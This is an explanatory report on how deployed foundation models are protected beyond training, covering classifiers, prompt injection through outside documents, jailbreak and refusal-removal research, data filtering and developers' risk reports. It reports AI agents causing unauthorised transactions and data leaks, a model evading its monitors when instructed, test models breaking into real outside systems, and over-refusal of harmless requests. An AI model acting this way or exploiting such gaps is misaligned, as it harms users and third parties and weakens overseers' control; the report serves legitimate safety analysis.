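# Inference-time safeguards for deployed foundation models: why training alone is not enough

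## Where can a safeguard act between a user's prompt and the model's reply?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or answering questions. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The companies that build and run these models build some protections against harm into the model during training and add others around the finished model. The outer protections are called inference-time safeguards, because "inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. They consist of checks on who may use the model, filters on requests and replies, limits on the other software it can operate, and rules about what the operator stores.

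Most large services use both. In an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe this as defence-in-depth, in which developers stack several safeguards because every known one has weaknesses, and hope that a later one catches what an earlier one missed.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal computing units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In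 post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by having people rate its replies and adjusting the weights to favour the kind they rated highly.

A training-time safeguard is built into the weights or the training data. A developer can remove dangerous material from the data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or use private training methods, which put a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can affect the model. Inference time is the period after training, when the model answers requests with fixed weights.

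A model's fixed weights can encode a general policy, but they contain no facts about the next request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about the weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies. The answer helps a student or a public health official, but it might also help an attacker. Whether it does harm depends on who is asking and why, which nobody knows until the request arrives. A model that has only the wording of the question must treat all these users alike or guess.

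In *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (2025), Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues distinguish alignment methods, which change a model's parameters during training, from guardrails, which work at inference time as an external system. An operator can update or replace a guardrail without retraining the model, which is a large practical advantage when a new attack appears months before the next model is due. However, guardrails require extra computation on every request and make mistakes of their own.

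The public uses a system rather than a bare model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing.

### A hospital assistant and two kinds of harm

Suppose a patient sends a hospital a two-page letter about new symptoms, which also mentions her sister's diagnosis, and a nurse asks the hospital's AI assistant to summarise it. Four parties affect the answer. The model developer trained the model. A cloud host runs the computers. An application builder, here the hospital's own IT department, built the assistant and connected it to the records system. The nurse is the user.

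This arrangement can cause two kinds of harm. Someone can misuse the model's abilities, for example to write malicious code or help with a fraud. Personal or confidential information, such as the sister's diagnosis, can also reach someone with no right to it.

The user is the obvious source of misuse, and can also cause exposure by looking up a neighbour's record. An outsider with no login can cause both misuse and exposure by planting text in a document that the assistant will later process. Three other parties mainly pose a risk of exposure. Another customer of the same cloud may share hardware with the hospital. An observer on the network cannot read encrypted traffic, but may learn something from its timing and size. The provider, meaning the developer or host that runs the model, handles the letter in readable form, so the hospital depends on the provider's staff, storage and security.

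### The path of one request

The steps below are typical, though services vary in their order.

| Step | Who mainly controls it | What is available here and was not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Cloud host, application builder | The identity behind the request |
| Input screening | Developer or host; builder sets options | This prompt and this letter |
| Assembly of the context | Application builder | The user's permissions, the records retrieved |
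| Computation | Whoever runs the model | The model's internal activity on this request |
| Output screening | Developer or host; builder handles refusals | The actual reply |
| Tool actions | Application builder | The specific action about to happen |
| Logging | Host or developer, under contract with the builder | Patterns across sessions |

The nurse signs in to the hospital's application, which forwards the request with a credential for the hospital's account. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* documents one such arrangement, in which Anthropic supplies the model and customers reach it through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. Microsoft handles sign-in, user roles and rate limits, and a customer can put the whole resource on a private network. These are interface controls, which are inference-time safeguards that limit who can reach the model, what they can send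 and what they get back. Training can't replace the account check, because anyone can type "I am a nurse" and the model has only the text to go on, whereas a sign-in system tests a credential. The hospital knows which nurse is asking, but the companies that handle the request afterward may be able to identify only the hospital.

Next, a classifier (a separate automated model that labels text as allowed or not allowed) examines the input. In the documentation for its Prompt Shields filter, Microsoft distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks by a third party who hides instructions in a document, email or web page. The patient's letter could contain the second kind. The nurse's request is harmless, but the letter came from outside, and the model receives both together as text, so it can treat a planted instruction as genuine. Microsoft lists data theft, fraud and the spread of malware among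 the aims of such attacks. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions in general, while a filter at this point can examine the particular letter.

Microsoft also offers a safeguard that re-encodes outside documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. It is off by default and makes documents longer, and the assistant occasionally mentions the encoding in its reply, which would confuse the nurse.

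The model needs more than the nurse's one-line request. Its context is everything it receives for one reply: the hospital's standing instructions, the prompt, the letter, and perhaps a medication list from the records system. The application builder decides what goes into it. Anything in the context can turn up in the reply, so the most useful safeguard at this step is to keep other records out by fetching only those that this nurse may open and that the summary needs.

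Then the model computes its answer, piece by piece. Training-time safeguards take effect at this step, since a trained refusal is one of the replies that the weights can produce. Whoever runs the model can also monitor the computation, or the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitors of internal computation still lack robustness, and training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can make its reasoning misleading. The hospital usually has no access to this step when it rents the model.

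Microsoft correctly describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that the model itself keeps no prompts or replies. But several optional features on the same platform store message history so that a conversation can continue.

Most services display the reply while the model is still producing it, so a filter that waited for the last word would delay the reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that check the reply as it streams and can stop it partway. The application then receives a refusal signal with a category and an explanation. In a hospital's application, the programmers have to decide what the nurse sees when this happens, including what to do with a half-finished summary.

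Builders may also try a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises them that another Claude model will usually answer the same request. Anthropic can automate the retry on its own platform, but customers who use Foundry must program it themselves. So the developer's safeguard can behave quite differently for the nurse depending on whether the hospital wrote the retry code.

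Filters for personal information, such as the one Microsoft offers in preview, also depend on the builder's judgement. A correct summary of the letter will contain the patient's name and symptoms, so a general filter would probably flag nearly all of the assistant's proper output. Only the hospital can decide that the summary should include the symptoms but not the sister's diagnosis.

If the assistant can take actions, such as filing the summary or booking an appointment, each action is another place to intervene. Microsoft supports checks at four points for such agents: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. Permissions can block some harmful actions more reliably than classifiers. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that summarises documents is allowed to read files but not to write or delete them. A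 planted instruction to alter the patient's record would then fail whatever the model does, but one to reveal something from the record might still succeed, because the assistant needs to read the record to do its job.

The hospital could require a nurse to approve each action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human oversight for high-stakes uses but notes that people tend to trust automated output more than they should. A nurse who has approved two hundred good summaries may not read the next one closely.

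The last place a safeguard can act is the log, which can reveal misuse that is invisible in any single request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who splits a task into innocent questions and asks them in separate conversations. Each question passes the filter, so only someone who compares sessions has a chance of noticing. Microsoft's abuse monitoring is designed to look for recurring content and behaviour of this sort. When it finds indicators of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, by AI models first and by Microsoft employees where necessary.

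Comparing sessions usually requires storing some record of them. OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and replies. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but Microsoft cautions that its own detection may become less accurate when a customer opts out of human review. For the hospital, reducing one harm at this step may increase the other, because a log that helps catch misuse may also contain another copy of the patient's letter.

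### Who can change the settings

Models on the same cloud service can be subject to different rules. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it hosts in Foundry and states that prompts are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic operates the service for Claude models in Foundry, even when it runs on Microsoft's computers, and content that Anthropic's safety systems flag is kept for Anthropic to review. If the hospital switches from one model to the other, a different company may read a flagged letter.

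Customers can also adjust some of the filters. Foundry's content filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the customer chooses the severity that triggers each one. For models that Microsoft sells directly, customers need Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off. The older version of the service is less strict. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* says that customers can disable content filtering for an individual deployment, either at the start or later, and that one way of connecting to these models has no filtering unless the customer builds it in.

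A hospital could have good reasons to loosen a filter, because letters from a trauma or psychiatric clinic routinely describe assaults and self-harm. Microsoft rates medical use of such terms as safe on its severity scale, but acknowledges in its troubleshooting advice that filters sometimes block legitimate content. In a clinic, these false positives could leave a nurse without summaries of the letters that most need attention.

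A builder can also loosen a filter by accident. When a builder assigns a set of filters to an agent, that set fully replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's set has no violence check on tool calls, so nothing scans those calls for violence. The labels are also confusing, because Microsoft's table describes the setting that flags content from low severity upwards as the "least restrictive", which seems backwards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to downstream developers as well as to the companies that train the models. In the hospital's case, an IT department that has never trained a model would have to do part of the safety work.

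All of this assumes that somebody runs the model as a service. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* contrasts restricted access, where the provider can limit and monitor use, with open release, where anyone can download the weights. A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines controls every step in the table. The letter never has to leave the building, and no outside company logs it. But the hospital also loses the developer's account checks, classifiers and abuse monitoring, and would have to install its own to replace them. Someone who downloads the same model to misuse it has no reason to install any.

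## Where do training-time safeguards against misuse stop working?

A hospital that runs a downloaded model still has whatever protections the developer built into the weights. The main protections against misuse are refusal training and filtering the training data.

Refusal training is part of post-training. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine the probability of every possible next token. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights to make the refusals more probable. In a common variant, the developer supplies two replies to each request, one that refuses and one that complies, and trains the model to favour the refusal. The model may still have all the knowledge it needs to comply, but it becomes less likely to use it.

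In filtering, the developer deletes documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training starts, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals can get little information about it. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

Refusal training and data filtering both have limits. Refusals do not carry over reliably to unusual requests, and users can put the knowledge that was filtered out of the training data into the prompt. Many requests are harmful only when certain people make them. Finally, a model's weights are slow to change after release.

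### Refusals and unusual requests

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to comply with a request it should refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because a change in wording or framing changes the model's answer even though the harmful intent stays the same.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training falls short. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and some prompts bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often follow a request in a form that its safety training never included.

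The tests covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even an incorrect one, so the figure probably overstates how much practical help an attacker would have got.

Those models are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues' argument that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves has held up better. They reasoned that a more capable model can handle more kinds of input, and safety training has to keep up. Results in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* fit this view. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributed the differences mostly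 to how much effort companies had put into defences.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in a reply safety training takes effect. Using harmful answers to 330 requests, they compared the probability of each token under safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma with its probability under the original models. The probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

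Making the original models, which had no safety training, begin each reply with a short apology and refusal cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A few opening words could therefore make a model without safety training look almost safe. When a reply already had a harmful opening, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from nearly zero without one.

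Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write these examples don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When a model instead learns from ratings of its own replies, nearly all its replies to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so training rarely penalises a harmful continuation.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain mathematically why training mainly changes the opening of a refusal. Once a refusal is under way, even the original model can easily continue it, so training has little to correct. Suppose the original model gives each later token of the refusal a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities at those positions, meaning how strongly those probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, is then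 less than C√(2ε), where C is a fixed constant. This limit shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain.

The assumption is strong, though. Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities nearer to 0.5 on two Llama models, and at that level the formula gives a limit of C, which implies no real reduction. They acknowledge that their data support only a weaker version of the assumption. The theorem seems more useful for explaining why the effect arises than for estimating its size.

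Their experiments also suggest that longer refusals would not be enough, because models could switch to a harmful answer even after refusing at length. They recommend training models to recover at any point in a reply.

Some newer training methods extend the effect of safety training beyond the opening words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which a model receives its safety examples. The resulting models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as conventionally trained ones between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method moves the effect of training away from the opening words by having the model assess a request before committing to an answer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models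 and settings, and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports the most impressive result. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one, and this version works on the model's internal activity. An automated attacker that learned by trial and error succeeded on 97% of harmful tasks against the open model Phi-4-reasoning. After consistency training, a fresh attacker trained against the improved model succeeded on none of 100. That is a large improvement, even though the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the same method left 4.5% of a fixed set of attacks working on another model, GPT-OSS-20B.

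### How much protection is a 91.5% refusal rate?

Commercial models have improved quickly too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The refusal rate for high-risk biology requests rose even more, from 5.8% to 97.3%.

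OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers used in production, so the figures mostly reflect the effect of training. However, the comparison favours Astra, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those models to score badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise particular attacks.

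A person whose request fails can try again. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, all ten of ten tries would fail about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰), so at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. With 26 tries, the chance of at least one success would reach 90%. To keep the risk over ten tries below 5%, the model would have to refuse about 99.5% of the time.

But the measured 8.5% is the share of test requests that got through, not the chance that any one try succeeds. Those requests might get through every time and the others never, in which case repeating one of the others would achieve nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal, though, might do better than the calculation suggests. The calculation shows why persistence matters, but it doesn't predict how often real attackers would succeed against Astra.

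OpenAI also tests models against persistent attackers, who adapt their approach over several turns. A model passes only if it doesn't give unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

A model's refusals can be much weaker than the system around it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, while $58 was enough for Grok 4.5. Sol was one of the two strongest systems in the comparison, even though its trained refusals failed on 41% of OpenAI's cyber tests. FAR.AI and OpenAI used different attacks, so their results are not directly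 comparable.

Training against misuse is still worthwhile. A trained refusal needs no second system, so it adds no separate check to each request, and a customer can't forget to connect it. It can also use the model's full abilities. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker may be able to converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't follow. If refusals keep improving as they did between Sol and Astra, the outer layers will have much less to catch, but they will still matter for requests where one successful attack could do great harm.

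### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Filtering training data has a different strength, in that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test the limits of filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted fairly harmless biology that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

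The full filter used a keyword search to find documents with at least two suspicious terms, then a classifier to decide which of these to delete. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword search found, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the total computation.

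A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

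The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the finished models further on new material. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about this result because the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, since creating the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000.

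In the open-book test, by contrast, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered ones did. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could still use the facts that filtering had removed when the abstract supplied them. This seems hard to avoid in a general-purpose model, because the hospital's assistant needs the same ability to summarise a letter it has never seen.

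How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is reassuring for single facts, which the experiment tested, but less so for a strong agent that can combine many papers and troubleshoot a procedure. The experiment's models were small and had no training in following instructions, so they could not represent such an agent.

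Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. With it, models trained on filtered data resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data, for example, has not reliably made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

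More precise filters could preserve more harmless knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. This balanced safety and usefulness better than removing whole documents, and it worked better as models grew, though the paper leaves models above 7 billion parameters to future work. The method still selects text by subject, so it also removes some harmless material. The paper concludes that filtering should not be the only safeguard at deployment.

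### Requests that depend on who is asking

A student and an attacker may ask about weaknesses in biothreat response in the same words. More training can change the model's reply, but it can't make the model answer the two people differently unless something in the context distinguishes them.

A developer can respond by making the model refuse more, but it may then refuse more legitimate requests too. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored higher than Sol for safety on dual-use requests, which have both beneficial and harmful uses (0.970 against 0.911), but lower for not refusing harmless requests (0.978 against 0.989). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern when it tested a version of Astra with safeguards. Astra refused more of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse than Sol did (82.9% against 66.2%), but allowed fewer of the harmless ones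 (95.3% against 99%).

Refusal rates can also mislead when read alone. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, refused more of the cyber jailbreaks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Training can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. On OpenAI's general safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones. Training can teach a model to tell the two apart when the wording or the earlier conversation contains a clue, but not when the requests differ only in who is asking or why.

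OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, stricter policy of refusing most dual-use cyber requests, and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. Both policies are in the weights, but the choice between them depends on account information from outside the model. OpenAI also loosens restrictions for vetted users. With trusted access, Astra completed 92% of requests for working demonstrations of security flaws, compared with 2.4% without it.

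Filtering faces the same difficulty at an earlier stage, since a virology paper may help a vaccine developer as well as an attacker. Building on the open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This would make access decisions easier to change, although someone would still have to decide whom to trust.

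### Fixing a model after release

Attackers keep developing new attacks after a model's weights are final. Sol's 59% came from a test whose prompts targeted earlier GPT models. Astra's score may well fall once attackers have had time to target Astra.

To fix a newly discovered weakness through training, a developer must collect examples, train the model on them, check that nothing else has got worse and replace the deployed model. This is manageable for weaknesses in refusals, at least when the developer hosts the model. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks, and it retests its models against known jailbreaks. A mistake in data filtering is much harder to correct, because the model has already learned the material and removing it cleanly means repeating weeks or months of pre-training.

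Such repairs don't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old copies. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from these copies. Earlier, Qi and colleagues raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with only six training steps on 100 harmful examples.

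Training is still the only safeguard certain to come with a downloaded model, and the type of training matters a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge, while Qi and colleagues measured willingness to help, so their step counts are not strictly comparable. But a developer planning to publish its weights has good reason to put more of its effort into the pre-training data, since it is much harder for others to restore missing knowledge than to remove a refusal.

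## What reasons do risk reports and system cards give for deployment controls?

A developer that hosts its own model can add controls outside the weights, and the large developers publicly explain why they do. When they release a model, they publish a system card describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, in which they estimate the risk from their models and defend the estimate with evidence.

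In such an argument, a deployment control is an extra margin of safety if the risk would be acceptable without it. But if the developer would have to withdraw its claim of acceptable risk once the control failed, the claim depends on the control, so it matters a great deal how well the control works.

### Early arguments and official guidance

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that is incomplete in itself but serves as a common basis for others to adapt to particular tasks. Its flaws can pass to everything built on it, so it makes sense to fix them at the source. However, they distinguished biases inside the model from harms that arise in a particular application, which the model's developer may never see.

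OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) argued more directly that developers should add measures at deployment, such as monitoring for abuse, as long as jailbreaks existed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and found that this made bad behaviour harder to produce but still possible through jailbreaks. The argument would weaken if trained refusals became reliable, but later documents give reasons that would still apply.

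One reason for deployment controls is that tests before release can miss problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2024) lists twelve risks in its *Generative AI Profile*, from information about weapons to data privacy, and warns that such tests may be inadequate or a poor match for the setting where people use the system. It advises organisations to keep monitoring after release, share information about incidents and plan how to switch a system off. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover any particular product, so it does not show whether any one model would be safe without its controls.

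The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case where release did depend on safeguards. In 2025, several companies added them to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, even though nobody had shown that the models were dangerous.

Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had reached none of the "critical capability levels" in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to stronger protections. That conclusion did not depend on filters, so for these severe risks the filters were an extra margin of safety, but such a claim holds only until a more capable model comes along.

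### OpenAI's conditions for releasing GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role to Google's framework. According to *Path to Astra*, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

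OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is too weak to do serious damage. It considers both attacks that a malicious user could direct and harmful actions that the model could take without being asked.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, later review of past activity, account bans and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic likewise supplies separate cybersecurity classifiers with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI says its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened critical systems. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. Because such a delay is expensive, it is better evidence than any statement that OpenAI treated the protections as a condition of release. However, the work included more safety training as well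 as controls outside the model.

In the system card, OpenAI justifies outer controls by noting that an attacker can split a task into harmless-looking steps, spread it over several accounts and tools, or take over a vetted user's account. This reason has little to do with weak refusals. Because of these tactics, OpenAI assesses whole campaigns, such as a break-in at an international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

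OpenAI makes a more modest claim about biological weapons. It rates Astra one level lower here, at High, where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer. For general users it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". The safety claim still depends on the controls, but they only have to make repeated help hard to get. If a future model could give a novice everything in one long reply, this friction would protect much less.

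OpenAI also trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they let through 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when the same attacks get past both.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to guard against harmful actions that nobody requested. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, the company's "primary lever" against such actions. OpenAI says that the monitors "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase", and hopes that future models will never trigger them. It also admits that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI still requires safeguards that can rapidly detect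 and contain harmful actions that nobody requested, so good alignment results alone would not have been enough for release.

The system card compares what training and a deployment control each contribute. OpenAI tested models in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is standing instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user for approval.

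| Rate of harmful outcomes | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol but barely changed it for Astra, and Astra's rate without the policy was lower than Sol's with it. Better training therefore reduced this kind of error more than the policy did, and left fewer errors for the policy to prevent. The policy still prevented more than a third of Astra's unauthorised transactions. But it works only if the model follows it, so it is a weaker test of outer controls than a separate classifier would be.

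OpenAI warns that its extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. If a monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the customer connects through the programming interface, as the hospital does, the task stops.

### What happened when Anthropic's filters were off

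Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's own processing tends towards conduct that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

Anthropic has listed several layers of protection against misuse. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting weaknesses.

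An accident gives some idea of how much Anthropic's safety claim depends on these layers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their replies. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

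Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated the risk as "very low". Anthropic has now changed that rating to "low". If the classifiers had only added a margin of safety, their absence from this traffic would not have changed the rating. Anthropic may also have lost some confidence in its controls generally, since it believes there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Either way, the rating depended on the controls, though it changed by only one step on a coarse scale.

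Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits OpenAI's view that an attacker would need sustained help. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people typed during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

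That is reassuring if the scan missed little, but a similar search at Anthropic missed a break-in. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It then found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. A much wider search, starting from about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

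The accident also shows how layers that look separate can fail together. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. So the people who might have noticed the missing filter had no record to check. In the 10% example above, this would be the case where the same event makes both layers fail.

Contractors also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain a credential for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the credential gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access only from an outsider's tip and ended it within 90 minutes.

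Anthropic's four break-ins had a related cause. A test partner had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions, as is standard for cybersecurity tests. In a comparable incident, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards, which were not in place, would have prevented this. Evidence that a classifier works on customers' requests is little help in assessing requests that never reach it, many of which come from developers' own staff, contractors and testers.

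### Why does Anthropic rate the risk from misalignment as low?

Risk reports and system cards rely less on deployment controls in their arguments when the threat comes from the model itself. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has analysed this threat more formally than any other.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in particular contexts. For each category, Anthropic considers the probability p that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm h if it does, and the fraction u of that harm that nobody prevents. The total risk is the sum of p × h × u over the three categories.

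Deployment controls mainly reduce u. Anthropic considers it likely that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment would be prevented, but only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. It gives no numbers for these terms in its core claims. As an illustration, controls that stopped three quarters of the harm would cut the risk to a quarter of its original level. Good evidence that lowered the estimated probability of severe misalignment from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would cut the estimated risk to a hundredth. So most of the argument rests on Anthropic's claims that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, that the expected harm from other kinds is low, and that current models are poor at acting covertly.

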